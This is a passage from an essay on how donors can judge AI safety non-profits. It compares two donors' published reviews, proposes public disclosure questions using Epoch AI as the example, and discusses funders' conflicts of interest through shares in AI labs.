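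Sevilla's personal motives are hard to settle, but Epoch AI has stated its position as an organisation. On its *Funders* page, Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and accepts that some of its projects may speed AI up. Even at launch, *Announcing Epoch* described the organisation's work as providing information to support AI strategy and improve forecasts. Epoch is therefore not really an AI safety organisation as defined here, although several people who follow the field had assumed it was. Donors who assumed the same can check Epoch's own description of its aims.

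One of the harshest critics felt bad about singling out Epoch, because it had drawn criticism by being unusually open about its motives. The critic guessed that for every group as candid as Epoch, at least three only pretended to care. Nobody has evidence for that number, but the worry is fair, since a group that thought like Sevilla and said nothing would have avoided the criticism.

### How two donors judged the field

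Most donors can't hold a public inquiry into every group. Two people who tried to judge many groups at once, and published their reasoning, used very different methods.

For *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens, an individual donor with about $40,000 to give, spent an hour or two on each of 28 organisations, most of which worked on AI policy. He asked whether a group focused on extinction or on milder harms, whether its proposals were specific enough to act on, whether it would oppose AI companies, and whether it needed the money. He stopped researching a group as soon as he found a reason not to donate to it. Most of his evidence was published work, which readers can check. For example, the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government and think tanks, had highlighted six pieces of work as relevant to AI. Dickens judged three marginally useful against existential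 risk, one irrelevant and two probably harmful.

Zvi Mowshowitz had more access, having advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of work on existential risk, on its grants in three separate years. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he gave each group a high, medium or low confidence rating. Even a low rating was meant as praise, because he left out groups he thought were poor choices. He warned that he had not had time for serious investigations and had relied heavily on rules of thumb.

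He also relied on information he couldn't share with his readers. He wrote that the Effective Institutions Project had helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab, which he knew from private information, and that some of the Center for AI Safety's best work was not public. To assess a British think tank, he asked a contact with experience in government.

| Group | Dickens, 2024 | Mowshowitz, 2025 |
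|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, which works on AI rules | Would not fund; its publications hardly mention extinction | High confidence; credible sources said it improved the EU's AI law |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank | Would not fund; the reports he read were mostly vague | Low confidence, but his contact was a fan |
| METR | Might fund with a lot more money; companies probably won't stop when it finds danger | High confidence; "the gold standard" for outside evaluations |
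| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt | Among his top five | High confidence |
| PauseAI US, which organises protests | Received most of his money | Not among the pause groups he lists |

The year between the reviews explains little of the gap, because Dickens wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that his opinion of most groups hadn't changed. He chose PauseAI US again and planned to give it $40,000. The two men mainly looked at different evidence. Dickens would underrate a think tank that publishes bland reports but gives officials blunt advice in private, though he thought weak public work was a reason to expect weak private work too. Mowshowitz could learn about the private work, but often from people who liked the group, and readers have to trust both him and them.

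They also disagreed about what would help. Dickens thought evaluations were of little use to someone who wanted an immediate, unconditional pause, so even perfect information about METR might not have changed his mind. Informed people disagreed about PauseAI US as well. A commenter from another group Dickens had reviewed called PauseAI "likely to be net-negative", though that group was also seeking funding.

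Neither review was a good test of sincerity. Dickens admitted that he couldn't tell whether most AI policy groups cared about existential risk, and that the "vibes" of PauseAI's leaders had counted a little in their favour. Both reviewers disclosed their ties, so donors can discount the affected verdicts a little. Dickens had friends at METR and at Palisade Research, one of his top five. Mowshowitz sat on the board of the organisation that used to house his top choice, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

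### A short disclosure list

Donors could rely less on impressions or private contacts if non-profits publicly answered the same few questions. The table uses Epoch as an example.

| Question | What Epoch has disclosed |
|---|---|
| What is the group for, in plain words? | Informing the public about AI; it is neutral on whether faster progress is good |
| Would it support a halt to frontier AI, and under what conditions? | It takes no position on policy; its director personally favours faster development |
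| How much money does it get from AI companies, and for what? | It names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic and describes the work, but gives no amounts |
| Do its staff own shares in AI companies? | It says that the organisation holds AI and chip shares, but does not cover its staff's own |
| What work has it turned down? | It publishes how it chooses partners, but no refusals |
| Which of its results have embarrassed a funder? | Its low score for o3 |

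Epoch AI does fairly well and now promises to disclose all industry sponsorship and data access. Donors should still ask how large the sponsorships are, because $30,000 and $3 million would create very different incentives.

The first two answers are easy to give, so they are useful mainly as a record that donors can check later conduct against. Answers about money are better evidence, because a group that lies to donors about it risks a lawsuit. Refusing paid work can be very good evidence, since an indifferent group would have taken the money. But a group could boast of refusing an offer that was never serious, so it should say roughly what the work was worth and, if possible, let the company confirm the offer. A careers charity could list the kinds of job it refuses to advertise.

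Contracts can prevent a group from answering questions. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* suggested asking questions such as "is there any funder you didn't disclose?" and accepting "yes", "no" or "can't reply". In December 2024, "can't reply" would have been enough to warn the mathematicians. The same commenter wanted Epoch to make a binding public promise never to accept secret funding again. Such a promise would help because the next company to ask for secrecy would know that Epoch couldn't agree.

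### Funders who own part of the labs

Donors have conflicts of interest too. Of the roughly 50 million dollars in donations whose size Epoch AI lists, about 48 million came from Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Much of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who created the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), led that investment round. A critic who briefly reviewed several grantmakers in 2025 found financial conflicts at Open Philanthropy, SFF and Manifund, a fundraising platform, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund.

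Grantmakers usually handle conflicts of interest by disclosing them and keeping the person concerned out of the decision. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it didn't make the decision more independent.

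Keeping one person out of a decision also can't help when the conflict affects all the funder's money. Suppose a foundation has 10 billion dollars, 5 per cent of it in a lab's shares, and a legal halt would halve the shares' value. The halt would cost the foundation 250 million dollars whichever employee handled the grant to the campaigners. The foundation could sell the shares, or let people with no stake in its wealth decide on grants that affect the lab. SFF takes a similar approach to the second option by having outside recommenders assess applications. Mowshowitz explains that Tallinn wanted the decisions out of his hands mainly so that people would stop pitching to him.

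A group that is richer when AI advances quickly has a reason to hope that it does, though there is a respectable argument for keeping the shares. Epoch says that gains on its AI investments would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most", meaning that the shares should do well if AI advances quickly. AI companies are also hard to avoid altogether, since they make up a large part of the stock market.

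A funder's grants are better evidence than its investments. According to *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, SFF was matching donations to MIRI up to 1.3 million dollars that year, although MIRI wants governments to halt the work that makes Anthropic valuable. An investor who cared only about his Anthropic shares would hardly have set up a fund that did this. Dickens believed that Open Philanthropy, by contrast, preferred respectable groups that played down extinction and would not fund groups that worked against AI companies. Grantmakers could answer such criticism by publishing how many applications they reject from groups that want a halt, and the usual reasons.

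The problem is likely to grow. Mowshowitz expected in 2025 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have a great deal of money to give away, and Anthropic's founders have since pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity. Safety groups may then depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with the companies the groups criticise. A watchdog could protect itself by limiting the share of its income from any one company's staff.

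### Could the questions become loyalty tests?

Asking whether a group would support a halt is the test most open to abuse. If donors reward groups for saying yes, groups will learn to say it and to mention extinction on their websites. People who are honestly unsure will then look worse than people who repeat what donors want to hear. Disagreement is also useful inside a research group, and a director who hires only people who favour a pause will hear fewer objections to bad arguments for one.

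Donors can reduce this danger by asking about decisions more than beliefs. For example, they can ask what a group would do if a company offered to pay for work that might speed up AI. That question is harder to answer with a slogan than "Do you take extinction seriously?", and donors can later check the answer against the group's contracts. They can also accept "our staff disagree" as a complete answer, as it is in Epoch's case.

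A second objection is that the questions put candid organisations at a disadvantage. Sevilla answered more fully than he had to, and critics used his answers against him. If donors penalise frank answers but not silence, sensible directors will not answer.

Donors can encourage groups to disclose their views by no longer treating silence as neutral. Suppose that four groups would honestly rate their willingness to support a halt at 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100. If they all stay silent, a donor can only assume the average, 50, so the first two gain by speaking. Once they do, the donor assumes that the remaining two average 30, so the third gains by speaking, and the donor can infer the last group's rating from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It breaks down if groups can lie without penalty, or if donors think a silent group may have no view, so it works better for questions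 about money than for questions about beliefs.

The most practical objection is that some groups need the trust of governments that dislike the idea of a halt. Mowshowitz cites the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that tries to influence AI policy from the political right without being expelled from that coalition. He disagrees strongly with some of its work but recommends it with high confidence, partly because it can talk to Republicans in their own terms. If donors made it endorse a pause, they might destroy the reason for funding it. Evaluators have a similar problem, because companies may not admit inspectors who have already said that the work should stop.

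Dickens is suspicious of this kind of argument. He thinks people who hide their views to gain influence often never use it, because they always want a little more first. Others replied that much political progress has come from people who gained power inside a system before they changed it. Both happen, and an outsider can seldom tell early on which is happening in a particular group.

Donors therefore shouldn't demand the same answers from every group. A group that needs political access can refuse to take a position on a halt and still publish its income from AI companies, its staff's shares in them and its secrecy agreements, since publishing these wouldn't offend officials. Its need for access is not a good excuse for refusing to answer the questions about money.
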